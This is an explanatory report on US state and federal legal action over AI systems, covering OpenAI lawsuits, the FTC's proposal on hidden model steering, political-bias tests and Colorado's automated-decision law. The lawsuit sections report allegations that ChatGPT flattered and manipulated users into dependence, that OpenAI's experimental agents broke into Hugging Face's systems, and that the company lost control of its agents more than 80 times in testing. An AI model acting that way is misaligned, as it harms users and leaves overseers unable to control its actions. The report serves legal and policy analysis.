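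Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest concerned lending outcomes rather than advertising. Earnest used statistical models, not a language model, to help decide who could refinance a loan. One factor was the default rate among past students at an applicant's college. The attorney general's office alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. The office also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

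Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models for unfair results, keep written rules for their use and report to the attorney general. These terms are stricter than those Texas obtained, because Earnest must look for discrimination even if it never advertises its models as fair. A lender can also meet them more easily than the developer of a general-purpose model could. Earnest knows who applied and who got a loan, but OpenAI usually doesn't know what happened to a person after a business used its model to judge them.

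### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. After reading reports that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions, and in some cases suicide or violence, the attorneys general asked for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "delusional" for outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot presents itself as human, so the term also covers ordinary hallucinations.

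The letter asks companies to test models for such outputs before release. Rite Aid and Earnest had accepted duties to test their systems, but each of those systems makes only one kind of decision. For a language model, a developer would need a test that predicts how the model behaves over weeks of conversation with a distressed user, and whether such tests work is a separate question.

Companies should also show a clear, permanent warning on the screen where people type. A warning is easy to add but may achieve little. Salvi and colleagues' warning and "Sponsored" label had at most a small effect on which books people chose. A user who already believes a chatbot's account of a conspiracy also has less reason to heed a general notice.

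A recall procedure would let a company withdraw a model that it cannot make safe. Recalling a chatbot is easier than recalling a car, because the developer can switch every user to another version within hours. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it reversed an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. A recall is much harder once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

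The attorneys general wanted independent auditors to examine the models and regulators to have access to the results. They also asked companies to let academics and civil-society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. These requests go further than the Texas settlement, in which Pieces could avoid an audit by explaining its figures. The right to publish matters because a company that pays an auditor and controls the report can keep bad results private.

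Authorities have also asked for safeguards modeled on data-breach laws. Companies would log incidents, publish how quickly they detect and respond to them, and directly notify users who may have seen harmful sycophantic or delusional answers. To do this, a company needs a reliable way to find those answers. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful answer, and an automated detector catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the notices would be unnecessary. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations.

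Finally, the letter asks each company to name executives responsible for these outcomes and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. An executive named this way answers mainly to the company. Rite Aid's chief executive, by contrast, had to certify compliance with a specific order, so a false certificate could have legal consequences.

The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026. Their letter was a request, so companies could lawfully decline. But the signers warned that harmful outputs might already violate state laws, and during 2026 several states began to argue this in court against OpenAI.

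### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In its deception count, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested, overstating what ChatGPT can do, and failing to warn about its dangers. The same count treats the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language as a false claim to human characteristics. None of the ten counts alleges discrimination against a protected group, although bias was the first fault CAIDP named in 2023.

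Florida alleges that OpenAI overstated what ChatGPT can do. It cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without mentioning that it can be wrong, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI could answer that buyers recognise such language as sales talk. Such language is also harder to disprove than Workado's 98% claim. Florida's case looks stronger where OpenAI made a concrete assurance to people likely to depend on it, such as its statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

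One of Florida's main figures for unreliability comes from an international study of news questions coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union. The state says 45% of chatbots' answers had errors or misrepresented the news, but that figure covers any significant problem, including poor sourcing. The study found major accuracy problems in about 20% of answers. It also combined results from four assistants, and Google's Gemini did much worse than the others. The 45% figure supports the claim that chatbots often mishandle news, but it does not show how often ChatGPT gives its users false answers.

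Florida is asking the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It also seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend largely on how the court counted violations. A misleading advertisement seen by a million users could count as one violation or as a million, in which case the maximum would be $10 billion.

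In September 2026 Florida asked for much more. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state requested a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues, to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The state also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT, and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* also describes this request. The injunction would be close to what CAIDP wanted from the FTC three years earlier and would reach well beyond false advertising. A judge would probably want to know who sets the guardrails and how to tell whether a model meets them.

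Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's effort to keep the case away from a state jury. Florida stated in its complaint that it brought no federal claims, although one count uses the standards of the federal children's privacy law to define an unfair practice under state law. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

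OpenAI's arguments in related private suits suggest how it may defend itself. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. If courts accept the second argument, it could defeat Florida's two defective-product counts, but it would do little against the deception count, because a company can also deceive people about a service.

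### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Counting Florida's case, courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

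The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it falsely described ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Bernard and Hendrix explain that, in the states' view, several of OpenAI's choices helped create a false appearance of safety, including a pledge of computing power for safety research that the company allegedly did not keep and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app. A broken pledge is easier to prove than the falsity of a general claim about safety, because a court can compare the pledge with what the company did. The states would still have to show that the pledge mattered to the people who chose to use ChatGPT.

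The suits also make sycophancy a consumer-protection issue. The states argue that OpenAI used agreeable answers and imitations of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it. This allegation goes beyond false answers, because a chatbot could mislead a user about how much it cares without getting any fact wrong. But ordinary training can also make a model flattering, so evidence of what OpenAI knew and when will matter to any claim that it deliberately manipulated users.

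Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) lists fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models. The testing restrictions reflect the suits' accusation that OpenAI let experimental AI agents break into other companies' computers. Iowa has a separate count about that testing.

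OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for younger users, and said it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry than for one company. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before that release. The states answered that the current version is not clearly less dangerous. The nonprofit Common Sense Media had found a week earlier that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

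Newer safeguards could weaken the case for an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct, but they do not erase penalties for earlier claims. OpenAI can also offer them in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune. A similar settlement could introduce safeguards like those in the December 2025 letter without a court deciding whether the law requires them.

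### Texas and California

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges that they broke consumer-protection law with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

California, which has led a state inquiry into OpenAI together with New York, filed its own suit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as being over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on a July 2026 cyberattack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The suit has little to do with what ChatGPT tells customers. California says OpenAI misled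 the public with assurances that it tested such experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight.

California wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order to remove the danger. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. OpenAI told the other states in October that its review had found nothing close to the July incident. If California obtains the company's internal records, a court can compare them with that statement. The FTC's 2023 demand has not yet allowed the public to make that comparison.

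## Can a safeguard against bias itself deceive consumers?

The Rite Aid order and the Earnest settlement both require the company to look for unequal results, and a company that finds them will usually adjust its system. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which that adjustment could break the law if the company hid it from the system's users. The policy concerns steering, or adjusting a model so that its outputs serve a chosen aim. In most of its earlier AI cases, the FTC objected to what a company claimed about a product, but here it objects to how a company might design one.

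### The FTC's argument

The idea came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies when state laws make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to approve its proposal and took public comments until July 31.

The FTC's argument starts with AI companies' advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the lines the FTC quotes, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.

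It then argues that consumers believe this. People ask chatbots about health, money and relationships, and the FTC cites a finding that more than 90% of the time they accept the answers without checking them. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency accepts that a system may pursue several goals at once, but assumes that consumers expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.

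A company that secretly pursues another aim violates that expectation, so the FTC considers it likely to be deceiving its customers. One of the agency's examples is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The FTC takes the same view whether the developer is motivated by its own politics, public pressure or a state law. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that this focus on deliberate choices generally excludes hallucinations. The agency also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity.

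The last step in the FTC's argument concerns pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC argues that a state cannot make a company deceive its customers. It names Colorado's revised AI law, which it reads as exposing developers to liability for discrimination that results from how customers use their systems.

Suppose an employer asks a model to rank 50 applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. To avoid liability in Colorado, the developer has trained the model to move applicants from some groups up a few places, without telling anyone. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer, who asked for a ranking by likely performance, whether or not the adjustment was fair to the applicants.

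### What a company would have to disclose

The developer could keep its adjustment if it told the employer about it. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the FTC's summary, under which the company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later disappears into the fine print probably wouldn't be either. The notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what people expect.

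In the hiring example, a line above every ranking such as "This tool adjusts rankings to reduce differences between groups" might satisfy the FTC. "AI can make mistakes" would not, because an employer would not learn from it that the developer had adjusted anything. Companies would have to guess whether most disclosures between these two are enough, since, as Steptoe points out, the FTC gives little guidance on what would suffice.

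The option of disclosure also weakens the FTC's case for pre-emption. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that a developer could obey both state and federal law by adjusting its system as Colorado requires and telling customers that it had done so. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), add that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. There seems to be no conflict unless a state forbids companies to describe their adjustments.

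The proposal has little legal force so far. The law firm BCLP says in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final version would be no more binding than the FTC's earlier advice on AI, and judges would still interpret the law themselves. Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to write a formal rule, with hearings and a body of evidence, to bind the whole industry.

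A policy can still change what companies do before any court considers it. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, fears that companies will stop testing for and correcting discrimination because they cannot tell which corrections the FTC would accept. It wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, as do the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and the eight other organisations it wrote for.

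### The rule for federal purchases

The federal government already applies a similar idea to the language models it buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires these models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers must not build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists ideas that the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

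The order also cites a real failure from February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew America's founders and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that was plainly wrong. It stopped Gemini from drawing people until it could fix the problem. This is close to what the FTC describes, because a hidden aim made the outputs less accurate. But users spotted the fault almost at once, whereas an employer would have little chance of noticing that a model had moved an applicant from twelfth place to ninth.

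The White House budget office issued guidance on the purchasing order on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and limits, and a way for users to report answers that break the two conditions. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. Under the order, a vendor can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing that prompt.

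Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the government may well be free to set such conditions when it buys models. They object to the FTC applying the same preferences to models that private companies sell to everyone else.

### How developers measure political slant

A vendor that promises neutrality needs a way to demonstrate it. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded questions on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had a language model grade the answers for five faults: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models did worst on emotionally charged questions,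 and strongly liberal wording biased their answers more than strongly conservative wording did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, that rate could be as high as 1%.

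Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same request written from opposite sides. For example, a pair might include one request to explain why the Democrats' approach to health care is better and another to explain why the Republicans' is. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well argued. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

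Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade both its products and their competitors, which is an obvious weakness. The company also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and its grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude's 92% of the time. That makes favouritism less likely, though two models trained on similar text may miss the same biases. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a chatbot.

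Ordinary readers see more slant than might be expected from these scores. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed answers from 24 models to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of 30 political questions, readers judged nearly all the models' answers to lean left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean in most models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted.

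Readers' judgments are not a neutral standard either. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite research by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who point out that even a representative panel of raters is likely to pass on the assumptions of its own society and time.

The FTC's theory is about accuracy, but a good score on any of these tests does not show that a model is accurate. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would get full marks for even-handedness, even though one would be false. A reader may also find a true answer slanted because it contradicts something she believes. A developer could fairly use such a test to support a narrow claim, such as "treats both sides evenly in 95% of paired requests", but not a claim that its model is unbiased or truthful.

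### Whether consumers expect what the FTC assumes

The FTC's argument is weakest in its evidence about consumers. The National Consumer Law Center traces the 90% figure to a news article about one Anthropic study of Claude's users. The researchers could track only 11 of the 24 habits they associate with careful use. They could not see whether someone checked the output by running Claude's code or showing a draft to a colleague. The center also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

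People can distrust chatbots in general and still not check a particular answer, because checking takes time. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the FTC on this point. It cites a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in search results click on its cited sources only 1% of the time. This is good evidence that people rely on AI answers. But as Sayyed argues, they may do so while expecting the developer to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC would need to show what consumers believe about the developer's aims.

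The advertisements do not settle whether a safeguard against bias deceives consumers. Sayyed regards lines such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that ordinary buyers don't take literally. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers see an implied claim in an advertisement, unless the claim is clear from the advertisement itself. The companies also promise different things, so someone who chooses Grok for "unfiltered answers" and someone who chooses Claude because it is "safe" may want different treatment of the same question.

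The FTC also hasn't shown that developers are secretly distorting facts now. According to Sayyed, its main evidence is a single news report of remarks by an Anthropic employee. Google's trouble with Gemini would have been a better example. The FTC could fill these gaps by surveying consumers and using its power to demand information from companies about how they design their models.

Sayyed agrees with the proposal that AI products have no exemption from the law, that a good motive does not excuse deception, and that a company cannot hide an important fact in fine print. He also finds it plausible that customers would mind if a system served a hidden aim instead of giving them the answer they wanted. He mainly recommends that the FTC look at each company's actual claims instead of assuming that the whole industry has made the same promise.

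FDD calls the proposed policy "an important step" but wants the FTC to also make companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. Its research found that American models cite state-aligned media disproportionately on international conflicts, partly because such outlets publish a great deal and don't charge readers. A reader would probably want to know that an answer about a war came mainly from one side's government. But this skew can arise without any decision by the developer, so FDD's request would extend a policy about deliberate steering to cover faults in the available sources.

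### Free speech and discrimination

Many critics argue that the First Amendment prevents the FTC from judging what a model should say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the proposal to a newspaper rule that few people would call consumer protection: an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The court has not decided whether the same protection covers training a language model.

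The FTC's best answer is that developers could still build whatever model they like, as long as they describe it honestly. Governments have long punished misleading commercial claims. The critics reply that a company would have to describe its own values in the government's terms, for example by announcing that it puts ideology before accuracy. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this problem by asking only for factual descriptions, such as "this model declines requests for medical dosages," rather than accusations such as "this model puts ideology ahead of truth."

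System prompts could supply such facts. The three groups think a requirement to publish them would be more likely to survive in court, because the text already exists and a company would not have to take a position on anything. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured at least some openness about system prompts. But developers also steer models through training, so the employer in the hiring example could read the whole prompt and find no trace of the adjustment.

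The FTC's examples make the speech problem worse because they concern "equity", historical injustices and laws against disparate impact, while the agency exempts cybersecurity limits. Sayyed notes that a user whose request conflicts with an undisclosed safety rule also fails to get what she asked for. The FTC might reply, perhaps rightly, that people expect safety rules, but it would need evidence of that too. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, agree with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but do not want the agency to take the states' place. "Trading many regulators for one does not solve the problem", they write, if the result still burdens innovation and expression.

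The ACLU agrees that the First Amendment protects many decisions about what a chatbot may write, but it argues that choosing whom to hire or lend to is conduct rather than speech, so states can regulate it. It cites a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the advertisements furthered illegal discrimination. On this view, Colorado can forbid discrimination whether a model or a manager ranks the applicants.

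That answers the FTC's complaint that state laws suppress truthful speech, but it does not fully answer the charge of deception. A vendor that promises "rankings based only on skills" and secretly adjusts them by group has made a false claim, even if the adjustment is lawful. The ACLU replies that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. That seems right when a correction removes illegal discrimination, but it is less convincing when a developer goes further than the law requires, because an employer who expects a lawful tool may not expect that adjustment.

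### Whether correcting bias costs accuracy

The FTC worries that laws against discrimination could force models to produce false results. The National Consumer Law Center argues that correcting bias instead makes models more accurate, because they learn from historical records that reflect past discrimination. Either side can be right, depending on how the records are flawed.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 borrowers, A and B, 50 people would repay a loan. The lender's records wrongly mark 10 of group B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because someone posted their payments to the wrong accounts. A model that follows the records approves 50 people in group A and 40 in group B. It makes the right decision for 190 of the 200 borrowers, so it is 95% accurate. If the lender corrects the error, the model approves 50 in each group, and its accuracy rises to 100%.

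Now suppose the records are right, and 50 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The model approves exactly those people and is 100% accurate. If the lender forces it to approve 50 in each group, it must approve 10 people in group B who will default, and its accuracy falls to 95%. Approving 40 in each group also lowers accuracy to 95%, because the model must then refuse 10 people in group A who would have repaid.

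Both lenders start with the same records, which show 50 repayers in group A and 40 in group B. Testing against those records would mislead the first lender, because they wrongly list 10 good borrowers as defaulters. The biased model would score 100% and the corrected one 95%. The lender might conclude that the correction had made the model less accurate, when it had made it more accurate. It can discover the mistake only by checking the records themselves, for instance by comparing a sample of supposed defaults in both groups with bank statements.

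Laws against disparate impact also do not usually require equal approvals. Where such laws apply, a lender can generally defend unequal results by showing that its model serves a real business need and that no less discriminatory method would serve it as well. The second lender might therefore keep its accurate model, or it might choose equal approvals anyway, for example because past discrimination had left people in group B with less savings to fall back on.

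Open-ended writing may have no correct results to count. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but a model's behaviour as a whole has no single correct version. Sayyed would therefore limit the FTC's theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system used the sources it claimed to use.

Deception law should treat the two cases differently in lending, where someone can count the errors. A software company that repairs faulty records gives the lender the more accurate predictions it wanted, so it is hard to say what the company has misled the lender about. A company that secretly overrides accurate predictions to make approvals equal leaves the lender with 10 loans that will default, which the lender would want to know before buying the software.

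## What do US state and city laws require when a model helps decide on jobs, loans or housing?

Lawmakers have tried to protect people whom a model helps to judge by making companies look for discrimination before anyone complains, and by giving each rejected person notice, reasons, a chance to correct errors and a human review. Colorado's 2024 law did both. Its replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the company's duty to look for discrimination but keeps the individual's rights.

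Bias often shows only when someone compares outcomes across groups. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 equally qualified younger people apply to an employer whose model picks 100 of the older applicants and 150 of the younger ones. An employer that compares the selection rates, 10% and 15%, finds an impact ratio of 0.67. If the model had picked both groups at the higher rate, 50 of the 900 rejected older applicants would have been picked, but none of the 900 can tell from a rejection letter whether they are among those 50.

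### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about work, credit or housing. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

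An employer using such a system needed a written risk-management programme. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, any risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about that risk. An employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Developers had to tell their customers how they had tested for bias. If a company did all this, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

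The act did not specify a test or a passing score, and companies did not have to publish their assessments. A careless employer might have copied the vendor's assurances into a form instead of comparing selection rates and finding the ratio of 0.67.

### The lawsuit and the pause

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the Colorado AI Act, which legislators had already postponed to June 30, 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds for the suit: free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power to burden interstate commerce. xAI argued that the act would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred.

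The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on April 24. It argued that the act violated equal protection because it compelled developers to discriminate by protected traits to avoid unequal results, and also let them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

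On the day the department joined the case, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court jointly with xAI and the department to suspend it, because new legislation seemed possible. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state could not penalise or investigate any violation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. HR Dive reports that xAI had to file that request or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado's adopting new rules or a new law. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

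A working group convened by Governor Jared Polis had drafted a replacement in March, but StateScoop reported in late April that no legislator had introduced it. According to the official bill record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

### What the 2026 law requires of developers

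The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when the output of "automated decision-making technology" materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not require a risk programme or an impact assessment.

Developers must describe the tool's intended and known harmful uses, the kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations, and must explain how to monitor it and how a person should review its results. They must also tell customers about significant updates. Because developers have to disclose only the harmful uses and limitations they know about, one that never tests for bias has little to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether the state's rules should make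 developers disclose their tests or admit that they did none, an admission that would at least warn employers before they bought the tool.

The company behind a general-purpose model may have no duties under the law. The duties apply only to tools that someone marketed, configured or sold for consequential decisions, and a company is not a "developer" if its component ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. A vendor that builds a résumé screener on a leading model would therefore have to document the screener, even though the bias might come from the underlying model. Draft rules published in August would require the vendor to collect any documents the model's maker had prepared under the law and pass them on.

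### Exemptions, enforcement and liability

Colorado's law has no general exemption for small firms or nonprofits, but it makes exceptions for several industries. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on discriminatory algorithms count as complying. Most rules do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to health-care providers and health plans covered by federal privacy law, except when those providers and plans hire. Federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and they can use the same notice if they add what Colorado requires. The law also does not cover advertising or fraud prevention.

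Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, so he can pursue an employer that sends no explanation much as he would pursue a false advertiser. Until 2030, he must first offer 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. He will probably depend on complaints to find violations, so he may miss hidden bias.

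A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the new act helps her by stating that developers as well as deployers may be liable, a point Workday disputes in *Mobley*. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. A court divides the fault between the two companies. If it found a vendor 70% responsible for $100,000 in damages and the employer 30%, many software contracts would make the employer reimburse the vendor's $70,000. The act voids such clauses, so the vendor still has a financial reason to look for bias even though no rule requires it to. Both companies may still buy insurance.

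### One applicant, from notice to human review

Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper in Denver is one of 200 applicants for a job in January 2027. The employer's screening tool runs on a general-purpose model and scores each application out of 100, and the top 20 applicants get interviews. The model is biased against long careers. It gives her 71, three points below the cut-off, but would have given 77 to an application with the same skills and a later graduation date.

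Before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants about it, and a prominent notice on its careers page is enough. The bookkeeper learns that software will play a part in the decision, but not how the software treats older people.

The employer then has to decide whether the score materially influenced the bookkeeper's rejection. The Department of Law's draft presumes that it did if the score was about her, someone used it in the decision and the outcome matched it. The employer can rebut this presumption, and the department considered two standards for doing so. Under the first, the employer would have to show that the score's effect was trivial, and a judgment the recruiter recorded before seeing the score would be good evidence. Under the second, it could be enough to show that a qualified recruiter reviewed substantial other information, which played a significantly larger role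 than the score. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the second standard in a revised draft of October 6. A recruiter who sees a score of 71 first may read the résumé less generously and still sincerely believe that the judgment was independent. If the employer rebuts the presumption, the bookkeeper has no right to any of the later steps.

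Here nobody read the résumés below the cut-off, so the law applies. Within 30 days the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the employer to give the rejected applicant her score, the main reasons for the rejection and any inferences the tool had drawn about her. "Internal standards" would be too vague a reason. An employer that could not accurately explain the main reasons would be breaking the law.

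This step is the most likely to expose a biased model. One example in the draft is a rejection based on guesses about an applicant's social class, drawn from her work history and address. A letter disclosing that reason could prompt a legal challenge. But a language model's explanation of its own score is also generated text, and it may leave out whatever actually lowered the score. The bookkeeper's letter might give a reason that sounds fair, such as that her experience "does not reflect current practice".

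She can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of data it used. These details could help lawyers find other people whom the same version had rejected, though they would not reveal the bias by themselves. She can also ask for her data and correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but the law does not let her correct a score or prediction. Her graduation date is accurate, so she has nothing to correct.

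Finally, she can ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, access to the original evidence and the power to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the tool. Under the August draft, the reviewer should not be the person who made the first decision, could not use AI to help, and would have 45 days to answer. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need. It gives the example of a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew her lease because a model counted rule violations she had been cleared of. A missed job interview may not qualify, so a small employer might refuse the bookkeeper's request because of the cost.

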